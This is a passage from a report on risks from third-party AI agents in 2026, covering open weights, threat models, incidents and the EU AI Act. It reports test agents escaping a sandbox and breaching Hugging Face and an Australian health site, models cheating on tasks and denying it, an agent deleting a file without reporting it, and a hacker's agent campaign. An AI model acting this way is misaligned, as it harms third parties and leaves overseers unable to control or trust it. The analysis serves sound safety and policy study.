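Defenders also have reasons to want these models. OpenAI sent Shankar a warning when he tried to use its models to test his own accounts, while open models without refusals let him continue. The security company Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for security work at nearly the level of the best closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety group SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of risky hacking and biology tasks and it refused none of them, which makes it convenient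 for attackers as well as defenders.

In 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter supporting open weights. Both companies have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips that run these models and Microsoft rents out computers. Anthropic has money at stake on the other side. Mozilla reports that policymakers in Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it.

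Much of the disagreement is about whether the benefits and the dangers come from the same models. The cassava model fits on a phone and won't be used to attack Chrome. A rule covering only the most capable releases would exempt it and most of the small models that people run at home. But it would also take away the models that put the most pressure on prices and that defenders find most useful. AISI also needs access to model weights for some of its safety research.

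An American ban also couldn't stop Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai from publishing more models. Chinese companies released nine of the ten models in Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models from January 2025 to August 2026. The United States could forbid Amazon to publish the next Ergo and forbid American inference providers to serve Kimi or GLM, but it couldn't delete the copies that people already have.

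## July to October 2026: agent incidents and the revised threat models

In the classic story of an AI catastrophe, a single developer trains one very powerful system, the training gives it goals that nobody intended, and it pursues them until people can no longer stop it. *How would a language model become goal seeking*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines training that rewards a translation model for using striking language whenever this makes business people likely to pay for more translator development, an aim no engineer would have chosen.

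The missing safeguard in this scenario is a reliable way to give a model the right goals, or at least to detect the wrong ones before release. The harm could reach everyone on Earth, but a regulator would know which company to inspect.

### What outside builders add

Third-party building leaves that danger in place and adds three others.

An agent's builder can give it a harmful goal. The model may then do exactly what its operator wants, so making it more obedient makes the harm worse. A model that refuses the request or a provider that closes the account could stop this, but operators who run altered open weights on their own machines have removed both safeguards. The scale of the harm depends on how many people want to cause it and what they can afford. One criminal using agents might have hundreds of victims. A biological weapon could have far more, though much less of the work of making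 one happens on a computer.

A careless builder starts with a harmless goal but lets the agent delete, spend or publish without approval. The scaffold lacks a limit on these actions, and the damage usually falls on the operator or on people nearby. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. It labels 622 as destructive actions. It rates about 79% of all the complaints as negligible or minor and 121 (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, a language model sorted them, and nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble, so they are weak evidence of how often agents fail. They do suggest that most failures people complain about are small.

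The last addition is a misaligned model running unsupervised. The operator's goal is fine and the permissions may be reasonable, but the model has picked up bad habits in training, such as cheating or working around obstacles. A developer testing the model has logs and staff to read them, while someone running it at home might be asleep. The operator of the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, for example, may have been asleep for part of its 59-hour run. One unsupervised agent probably can't do much damage, but many could, because every copy of the model has the same habits.

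### One hundred thousand agents

With a single developer, the main question is whether its system fails. With many builders, it also matters how many agents are running.

Suppose 100,000 agents run for a year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious failure, such as wiping a clinic's records. If the failures are independent, the sum is short:

```
chance of no failure    = (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.37
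chance of at least one  = 1 − 0.37 ≈ 0.63
```

Among 100,000 agents, a failure that each would have about once in 100,000 years has a 63% chance of happening at least once this year. The chance of exactly one failure is 37%, of two 18%, and of three or more 8%. Among a million agents, at least one failure is almost certain, and the expected number is about ten.

The failure rate here is invented because nobody has measured the real one, but the number of agents is plausible. Moltbook's database alone held login tokens for 1.5 million agents, although many of them may never have done anything.

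Real builders also differ in how careful they are. Suppose 99,000 of the agents come from careful builders and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, while the other 1,000 come from careless builders and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The chance of at least one failure is then about 67%. Eliminating failures among the carefully built agents would lower it only to 63%, but halving the failure rate of the carelessly built ones would lower it to 45%.

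This is the best argument for the view that the least careful builder determines the risk. It also explains why evidence about typical builders, like Anthropic's finding that most tool calls come from agents with some safeguard, is less reassuring than it seems. But the argument assumes that every failure is equally bad. A bank's carefully built agent can lose far more money than a hobbyist's careless one, so a regulator who focused only on hobbyists would miss some of the largest possible losses.

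### When agents fail together

The 63% figure also depends on the failures being independent, and they aren't when agents share a model, because they also share its flaws. A prompt injection that works on one agent may work on the others the same day.

The table compares three worlds, each with 100,000 agents. Every agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given year, so each world averages one failure a year over the long run.

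| How failures happen | Chance of any failure in a year | Number of failures when it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent fails independently | 63% | Usually 1 or 2 |
| A flaw in a shared model surfaces in one year out of 1,000 and affects 1% of agents | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| A flaw in a shared model surfaces in one year out of 100,000 and affects every agent | 0.001% | 100,000 |

When agents share a model, a year without failures is more likely, but a bad year is much worse. A health service can recover one clinic's records from a backup, but it may not have the staff to do this for 1,000 clinics on the same morning. There would also be no small failures beforehand to learn from, so a regulator who judged agents by their record would think they were safe until many failed at once.

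Real agents face both kinds of failure. Almost all the prominent agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued relied on three model families, so shared failures deserve more attention than they get in the simple calculation. But a single fix to a shared model can also correct the agents built on it, at least when the model's developer still controls the weights.

Using a mixture of models should help, but different companies' models often have similar faults. The UK's AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

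Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tried to stop models from cheating by instructing them not to, which is what most builders would try first. He gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With no instruction about cheating, all but one model cheated, mostly by finding published answers or reading them from the test's own files. The models appeared to pass 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A strict warning that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed exercises by cheating, and four cheated more with a warning than without one.

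Bad behaviour can also spread from agent to agent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. In the first round, when agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work but it was still empty, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

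In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. Cheating on an assignment is very different from wiping a clinic's records, and Vaid designed the experiments so that agents could easily copy each other. But builders increasingly run agents in teams that share notes, so deleting one bad agent while leaving its notes in place may not solve the problem.

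### More than 100 companies for $5,000

The clearest case of a builder with a harmful goal became public on October 19, 2026. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had broken into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins.

The hacker used Cairn, a free, open-source program that coordinates several agents on a hard problem. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, was scanning the web for copies of Cairn that their operators had accidentally left open to outsiders. From about October 2, he found roughly two dozen in malicious use and quietly monitored their activity.

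Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, gives the details of the most prolific operator:

- The campaign began on September 25 and targeted online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan.
- The hacker's instructions came to fewer than 100 Chinese characters.
- By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and got into more than 100, or roughly one in twelve.
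- A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours.
- Fagerland estimated the cost of the model calls at $5,000, or about $50 for each success.

Which models the hacker used is less certain. The hacker appeared to use a mixture of China's DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code. But Claude Code can run other companies' models, so its use doesn't prove that the hacker used a Claude model. If the hacker did, Anthropic would have received some of the traffic. DeepSeek might have received more of it if the hacker used DeepSeek's API.

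This hacker had to do far less than the operator of the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hacker downloaded a ready-made framework, wrote a paragraph and left the agents to work on their own. Fagerland, who has nearly three decades of experience, was impressed by some of what the agents worked out without help.

The harm is harder to judge because Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took, though a hundred minor websites are worth much less to a criminal than one bank. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information, and Cummins was investigating a site that a supplier ran. Companies have a reason to play down a break-in, and most of the other victims didn't reply.

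Cairn's author wrote on X that the program was not designed for hacking and that harmful uses are "not my intention". That is a fair defence of a general-purpose tool, and the author could have done little about such uses once the code was public, because nobody needs an account to run it.

Fagerland could watch the operators only because they had failed to secure their own software. He would have missed any who had secured it, so two dozen copies is a minimum. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counts at least three separate attackers using Cairn to steal money or keep long-term access to victims' systems. One operator Fagerland observed stole a large amount of credit card data.

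Other security companies found similar campaigns. In September, according to Claims Journal, the Israeli firm Gambit Security documented agents that helped breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers another attack tool. All of these firms sell protection against hackers, but the evidence for the basic pattern doesn't depend on any one of them.

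### The intrusions by OpenAI's own agents

The most famous incidents of the same months did not involve outside builders. On July 16, Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own.

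OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack in what it thought was a restricted environment. *OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber security incident* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company had switched off the usual protections against high-risk hacking for the test. The agents escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe case the company has found and attributes it mainly to a very capable research model that the company had never released.

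OpenAI searched its records more widely and found more cases. In June, during an internal evaluation, its models were looking up statistics about Australia when a government website blocked them. They got around the block and reached public and non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) reports that the models also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said the models obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and it found no evidence that they had accessed patient records.

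OpenAI discovered the Australian intrusion in August and told officials on September 10. *Rogue OpenAI agent targeted Australian government site* (Jones, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office had heard by September 15. Albanese complained to Altman that this had taken "way too long", and *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026) apologised for both the intrusion and the company's response. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations by late September. Some had suffered only what OpenAI calls "agent spam", unwanted material that an agent posts on somebody's site.

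These incidents are close to the classic threat model, since one developer was running its own models and they pursued a goal in ways it hadn't intended. But the goals were ordinary, answering test questions and looking up statistics, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents were seeking power. People disagreed about whether this made the models "rogue", though the organisations whose servers were breached had the same work to do either way. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom calls the Hugging Face incident the clearest warning shot so far and discusses an article that denies in its headline that the models went rogue.

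The incidents suggest that keeping agents inside careful institutions is not enough. In August AISI disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had acted against real people and organisations while it was testing them. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that the models tried to trick people into adding malware to an open-source project. AISI didn't train either model, so it was effectively an outside operator, though far more expert than most. If its staff can lose control of a test, a small business that gives an agent internet access probably shouldn't assume it will do better.

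### What the choice of model changes

A builder can't retrain a closed model, but can choose a different one. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives some idea of how much that choice matters. The tracker's reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

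Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent assigned to free up disk space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Several of the figures below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column shows the chance that an agent would cheat at least once in ten runs, assuming the runs are independent.

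| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Chance of cheating at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 87% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | Over 99.9% |

The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. A builder who completed 1,000 such runs would expect about eight cheats with GPT-6.2 Astra and about 628 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The choice of model made a bigger difference than Kouremetis's strictest warning, which cut cheating to about a quarter of its original rate. Picking a trusted company isn't enough, since Google's models are spread over most of the table.

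Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst. This is a concern for fully local agents, because open-weight models are the most likely to run without a provider monitoring them. However, the two lowest-scoring models were both closed.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, yet OpenAI also makes the best-behaved model in the tracker, GPT-6.2 Astra. This may be because the intrusion mostly involved an unreleased research model, and OpenAI then had about four months to improve before it released Astra. Gray Swan can test only released models, so its scores are weak evidence of how the models inside a developer's laboratory behave.

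The tracker is most useful to builders who want their agents to behave, which is most builders. Careless builders who never change the default model get whatever cheating rate it has, so the companies that choose the defaults for frameworks and hosted platforms could prevent a lot of trouble by choosing models that cheat less. Malicious builders have little reason to use Gray Swan's ranking, except perhaps to avoid models that falsely report success, such as claiming to have stolen a password.

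### Are developers still the main source of risk?

One could conclude from the same summer that outside builders are a distraction. Developers have the strongest models months before anyone else, run them in large numbers, and sometimes switch off the safeguards to see what the models can do. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure, and that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating before the Hugging Face attack. *Rogue AI* (Furze) counts three large laboratories that admitted to intrusions within a fortnight. The rules for API customers and intermediaries would not have prevented any of this.

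Victim counts don't settle how much of the harm came from outside builders. OpenAI notified dozens of organisations, while one hacker using Cairn broke into more than 100, but OpenAI's total includes agent spam and the hacker's includes a product support page. The totals also rest on very different evidence. OpenAI discovered the Australian intrusion months later by searching its own records. Nobody can search the records of every home computer, so outside builders' share of the harm is probably larger than it looks.

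The developer's incidents are worrying mainly because of what they imply about stronger models, while the outsiders' incidents are worrying mainly because other people can easily repeat them. If the next research model is much better at hacking than the last, a single escape could matter more than a thousand Cairn users. But an open-weight model of similar ability may follow within months, and then anyone with a server can run the same experiment without OpenAI's staff to investigate afterwards. It makes sense to fix the laboratories first because there are only a few of them, but policy should also address agents built elsewhere.

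### Whether society can adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer a more optimistic view. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI changes the world only as fast as people and organisations put it to use, which is usually slow enough for institutions to respond. They think confining powerful AI to a few companies would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure. They would focus mostly on resilience, such as better defences in the places attackers target.

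The table of shared failures supports part of this. A society can learn from independent failures because they come one or two at a time and each shows people what to fix. If everyone depends on the same model, there are fewer small failures to learn from, and disasters are larger. Hugging Face is a decent example of resilience because it contained the intruding agent before knowing whose it was. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a similar conclusion in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

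But the builders' failures may not be independent, because thousands of builders may use the same three model families or the same framework. Adaptation also takes time. Cairn's agents needed about a day to get into a website, and a small shop with no security staff may need months to discover a break-in. Hugging Face is a technology company with many engineers, so its response tells us little about how that shop would cope.

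Resilience is still the only one of these approaches that works against every kind of builder. A shop that fixes its website is safer from malicious operators, careless ones and OpenAI's test agents, and it doesn't have to know which of them it is dealing with.

### Goals in plain language

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would object to simply adding all this to the classic danger. They argue that agents built from language models lower the risk of extinction because they ease three old problems. A builder can state a goal in ordinary words instead of translating it into a mathematical reward, which often rewards the wrong thing. The agent is less likely to learn a different goal from the one intended, since its goal is a sentence in a file. People can also read its plans, unlike the numbers inside a trained model.

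If they are right, the spread of agents since 2023 has been partly good news. A company that can get useful work from a readable agent has less reason to train a system from scratch to pursue goals of its own.

Critics answer that the sentence in the file is only one influence on what the agent does. The underlying model also has habits from its training that nobody wrote down or can read. Developers have since relied more on training that rewards models for completing tasks, which brings back some of the problem that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped to avoid. The evidence from 2026 mostly favours the critics. Kouremetis told models in plain English not to cheat, and some cheated anyway. OpenAI's agents broke into a government website to complete an ordinary task. If a model won't admit to cheating when AISI asks, its written account of itself is also less reliable.

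The argument is stronger when applied to investigations. Fagerland could follow the hacker's agents because Cairn kept records that a person could read, and Reuters identified the victims from the same records. An attack by a system that planned entirely in numbers would have been much harder to reconstruct. But readable plans can help before the harm is done only if someone other than the operator can see them, and in this case outsiders could see them only because a server was badly configured.

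## 2025 to 2026: the EU AI Act and people who build on another company's model

Unlike California's vetoed SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act imposes duties on people who build on another company's model, even if they train nothing themselves. The Act's training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies only to models. AI systems, including agents, fall under separate rules, which depend mostly on what the system is for.

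The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, does not mention agents. The European Commission, which writes guidance on the Act and enforces part of it, thinks the existing definitions cover them. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Commission says that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface, so the rules for general-purpose models and the rules for AI systems both apply. The Commission calls its thinking about agents "only preliminary".

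### Three roles

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest amendments, contains the definitions of the three main roles:

- A model provider develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.
- A system provider does the same with an AI system, or puts one into service under its own name.
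- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

An agent's builder is usually the system provider, and a business that operates the agent is a deployer. If a shop builds its own refunds agent on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the model provider and the shop is both the system provider and a deployer. If the shop buys the agent from a software company, that company is the system provider and the shop is only a deployer.

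Model providers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data, have a copyright policy and tell builders what the model can and can't do. If a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the code has developers test these models with tools and scaffolds attached, much as Davidson and colleagues recommended in 2023. Developers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

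System providers and deployers have few duties unless the system is "high-risk". For most agents, the main duty is transparency, which includes telling people they are dealing with an AI. The Act also bans some practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm.

### The one-third rule

Someone who modifies a model can become a model provider too, but the Commission has set the bar very high. Under its 2025 guidelines, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP:

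```
the line            = 10^25 ÷ 3      ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
a small fine-tune   = 10^20 ÷ 10^25  = 0.001% of the original
a scaffold          = 0 ÷ 10^25      = 0% of the original
```

The fine-tune would have to be about 33,000 times larger to meet the threshold, and a scaffold could never meet it. Most people who build agents will therefore never become model providers, and the Act can regulate them only through its rules for systems.

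Many developers keep their training compute secret. According to the law firm Freshfields, if a builder can't find or estimate the figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. Builders who exceed it only have to document their own changes and any new training data, not the whole model.

The rule suits a company that fine-tunes a model to write in its house style, since making that company document the original model would be pointless, but it works badly for people who remove safeguards. Anthropic used 2,200 chip-hours to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, which is roughly 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP on an A100 at full speed. Even on a chip ten times as fast, the total would be less than a hundredth of the threshold for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute threshold is only a guide, and the Commission says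 it will consider individual cases. It could argue that removing refusals changes a model's systemic risk enough to count, but it would first have to find the person who removed them.

A builder can also become a model provider without modifying the model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes that the original developer keeps the model duties unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market. If the developer has done so and a builder still sells a product containing the model in the EU, the duties pass to the builder.

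### What makes an agent high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers eight areas, including education, employment and the administration of justice. The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

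An agent's classification therefore depends on its job rather than its model. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives the example of an agent that summarises internal documents and may be subject to few duties. If someone connects that agent to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants, it may become high-risk, even though the model and most of the code are the same.

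The Act's requirements for an agent depend much more on its use than on its permissions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents by the rules they trigger. A customer service agent that pays refunds mostly faces transparency requirements, unless it helps make credit or insurance decisions. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk. This approach makes sense if the aim is to protect people from unfair decisions about their lives, but it does little to prevent accidents. An agent that could empty a shop's bank account might face fewer requirements than one that can only rank job applicants.

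Adding a person to approve the agent's decisions doesn't change the classification, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Dividing the work among several agents doesn't change it either, since Enzai, a company that sells AI compliance software, reads the Commission's draft guidelines as treating agents that work together on a high-risk decision as one system.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their builders may not know what customers will do with them. Gardhouse and colleagues consider it unsettled whether a provider could avoid the high-risk rules by stating a different purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, high-risk uses count as part of a system's purpose if the provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude them. A disclaimer in the terms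 of service isn't enough to exclude sorting job applications if the advertising shows the system doing it.

DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, objects that this effectively presumes that widely marketed general-purpose systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers openly advertise uses in recruitment and legal research. That describes the draft fairly, but providers that advertise for recruitment can hardly complain about having to follow the recruitment rules. The more serious problem is that a provider can escape the rules by rewriting its website, which doesn't make the agent any safer. Even final guidelines wouldn't bind the courts.

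### A firm selling a recruitment agent

Suppose a small firm in Lisbon sells an agent that reads CVs, ranks applicants and books interviews. The agent runs on a closed model accessed through an API. Under the Act, the firm is a system provider, the employers who buy the agent are deployers, and the agent is high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but the law firm Cuatrecasas notes that systems that profile people cannot use this exemption. Ranking applicants by their work history and skills almost certainly involves profiling.

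Once the high-risk rules apply, the firm will have to manage risks throughout the agent's life, keep technical documents and logs, design the agent so that people can oversee it, and show that it is accurate and secure. The firm will also have to assess whether the agent complies before selling it, and monitor it afterwards. Employers will have to follow the firm's instructions, assign someone competent to supervise the agent, keep its logs, and tell applicants about its use.

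The firm can't do all of this alone because it didn't train the model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, strengthens the firm's position. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its model and tools must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Authorities can fine those that don't. A small firm still has little bargaining power against OpenAI, but it can now cite a legal duty.

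An employer might instead turn a general-purpose assistant into a recruitment agent. This changes the assistant's intended purpose, so the employer becomes the system's provider and takes on all the duties of the firm in Lisbon. The assistant's original provider must then share documents and known failures and allow testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. That same statement keeps the general-purpose assistant out of the high-risk category. An employer that ignored it would have a provider's duties without being entitled to the original provider's help.

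### A volunteer publishing a framework

A volunteer who publishes a general-purpose agent framework may not be providing an AI system. A library that only runs a loop and connects tools can't produce anything until someone adds a model. A finished program like OpenClaw, which comes ready to connect to a model, looks much more like an AI system.

If the software is a system, the volunteer can rely on the Act's exemption for systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption ends if somebody puts it on the market or into service as a high-risk system, or if the Act's bans or transparency rules apply to it. Under the draft guidelines, a volunteer who writes that the software "can do anything" might give it a high-risk purpose and so lose the exemption.

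A pure hobbyist probably has a second defence, because a system is put on the market only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it is free. The defence is weaker for a project that sells hosting or support. For both, the easiest protection is to exclude high-risk uses clearly in the documentation.

The volunteer also has no duty to help the firm in Lisbon, because the 2026 amendment exempts people who publish tools and components under free and open-source licences from the written agreements. The exemption is reasonable, since few people would publish free code if every business that used it could demand technical assistance. But it leaves the firm to examine the framework on its own or pay someone else to do it.

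General-purpose models have a separate and narrower open-source exemption. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, let anyone use, change and share the model, and not make money from it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that charging for commercial use counts as making money, and so does collecting users' personal data, unless this is strictly for security. Developers who qualify can skip most of the paperwork but still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Models with systemic risk get no exemption, so the developers of the most powerful open models have the same duties as OpenAI.

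### A person running an agent at home

Someone who runs a fully local agent to sort their own inbox has no duties as a deployer, because the use is purely personal. The model's developer and anyone who sold the scaffold may still have duties.

The personal exemption covers deployers, but someone who builds an agent for their own use, rather than downloading one, could technically be its provider. This hardly matters for an agent that only sorts personal mail, because that isn't a high-risk purpose. If the agent also writes to strangers, the provider's duty to make clear that they are dealing with an AI might apply, though an authority seems very unlikely to pursue someone over, for example, an email to a plumber.

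The exemption ends when the use becomes professional. If the same person runs a café and asks the agent to rank applicants for a job there, they become a deployer and probably also the provider of a high-risk system.

If the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had lived in the EU, they might have argued that their "social experiment" was personal use, so a deployer's duties didn't apply. Shambaugh would then have had to rely on other laws, such as defamation or data protection law. A criminal who runs agents at home also faces far more legal risk from ordinary hacking laws than from the AI Act.

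### What applies in December 2026

The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for high-risk systems by April 2025 and then extended the deadline to August, but the bodies missed both deadlines. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that they had published only one standard, on quality management. The EU gave these delays as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

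| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans; duty to help staff learn about AI, which the EU has since softened |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, though models already on the market have until August 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; fines for model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August |
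| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, postponed from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products, postponed from August 2027 |

In December 2026, then, the recruitment firm has almost none of the duties that come with a high-risk agent. If the agent chats with applicants, it must tell them it is an AI. Nannini and colleagues note that data protection law already limits fully automated decisions about people. The AI Act's bans also apply.

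The firm might avoid the high-risk rules for longer if it starts selling the agent before December 2027. The rules would then apply only once it significantly changes the design, and it could keep selling copies of the old design to new customers. This exemption is harder to keep for an agent than for a machine, because when the model's developer retires the old version, the firm must switch to another, which could easily count as a significant change. A firm using downloaded weights could keep the same design for years, so it has a modest reason to avoid updates, including some that would make the agent safer.

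### Who enforces it

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models across the EU. Since the July amendment, it also supervises most AI systems whose maker trained the underlying model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

The AI Office would therefore supervise ChatGPT Agent, while HubSpot's Breeze agents, which run on OpenAI's models, would normally fall to national authorities. So would the Lisbon firm's agent. If it began rejecting everyone over 50, a national authority would investigate, but would have to request OpenAI's technical documents through the AI Office. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that this division will delay action against agents and that governments lack the money and expertise to act. The EU has acknowledged that its members were late in setting up their authorities.

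For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect offices, demand access and order a company to keep data that an investigation needs, but such an order can't recover data that is already gone.

Enforcement has so far concentrated on model developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how many there were and where they affected the EU. An open letter to EU leaders complained that the strictest duties rely on what developers report about themselves. A forum that advises the Commission discussed whether to work next on agents or on AI companions.

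### Whether the Act fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act fits agents badly. In their view, its drafters assumed that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party has a distinct role. Their example is an office vending machine that Anthropic let Claude run. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

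The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate. Accuracy is easy to measure when a program sorts labelled photographs, but it is much less clear what accuracy means for a recruitment agent that runs a whole hiring process. The same difficulty arises for an agent that runs a vending machine for a month, though that agent wouldn't be high-risk.

Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic about the law. They think legislators defined an AI system broadly so that the definition wouldn't need revising for every new design, and that agents clearly meet it. They advise providers to begin by listing the agent's external actions, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They also want limits on an agent's access to be enforced outside the model, where a prompt injection can't override them.

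But they conclude that some high-risk agents can't currently comply. Suppose the recruitment agent keeps notes on which applicants employers liked and uses them in later rankings. After six months it might favour people from certain universities, although nobody changed the code. The firm would have to show whether it had anticipated this in its original assessment, and it couldn't do so without a record of how the notes changed the rankings.

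Both teams recognise this problem and differ mainly over what should change. Nannini and colleagues have the better argument on recruitment, because a firm that can't explain why its agent's rankings changed shouldn't be selling that agent to employers. Gardhouse and colleagues are more convincing about general-purpose agents, whose risks depend on tools and goals that someone else adds after the sale. They also find that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse and leaves most of the prevention to the code for model developers.

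Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, suggest moving oversight to the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents as they work across different systems. Regulators would then look at scaffolds, which the one-third rule does not cover. This oversight would be most practical on hosted platforms and much harder on thousands of home computers, especially if the volunteer who wrote the software is exempt.

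## 2025 to 2026: American law and responsibility for third-party agents

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's. California and New York have passed safety laws for the companies that train the strongest models, and six large companies have made voluntary promises to the White House. These measures mostly don't cover people who build agents on someone else's model, who are instead subject to much older laws on negligence, faulty products and hacking.

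### Whom the frontier laws cover

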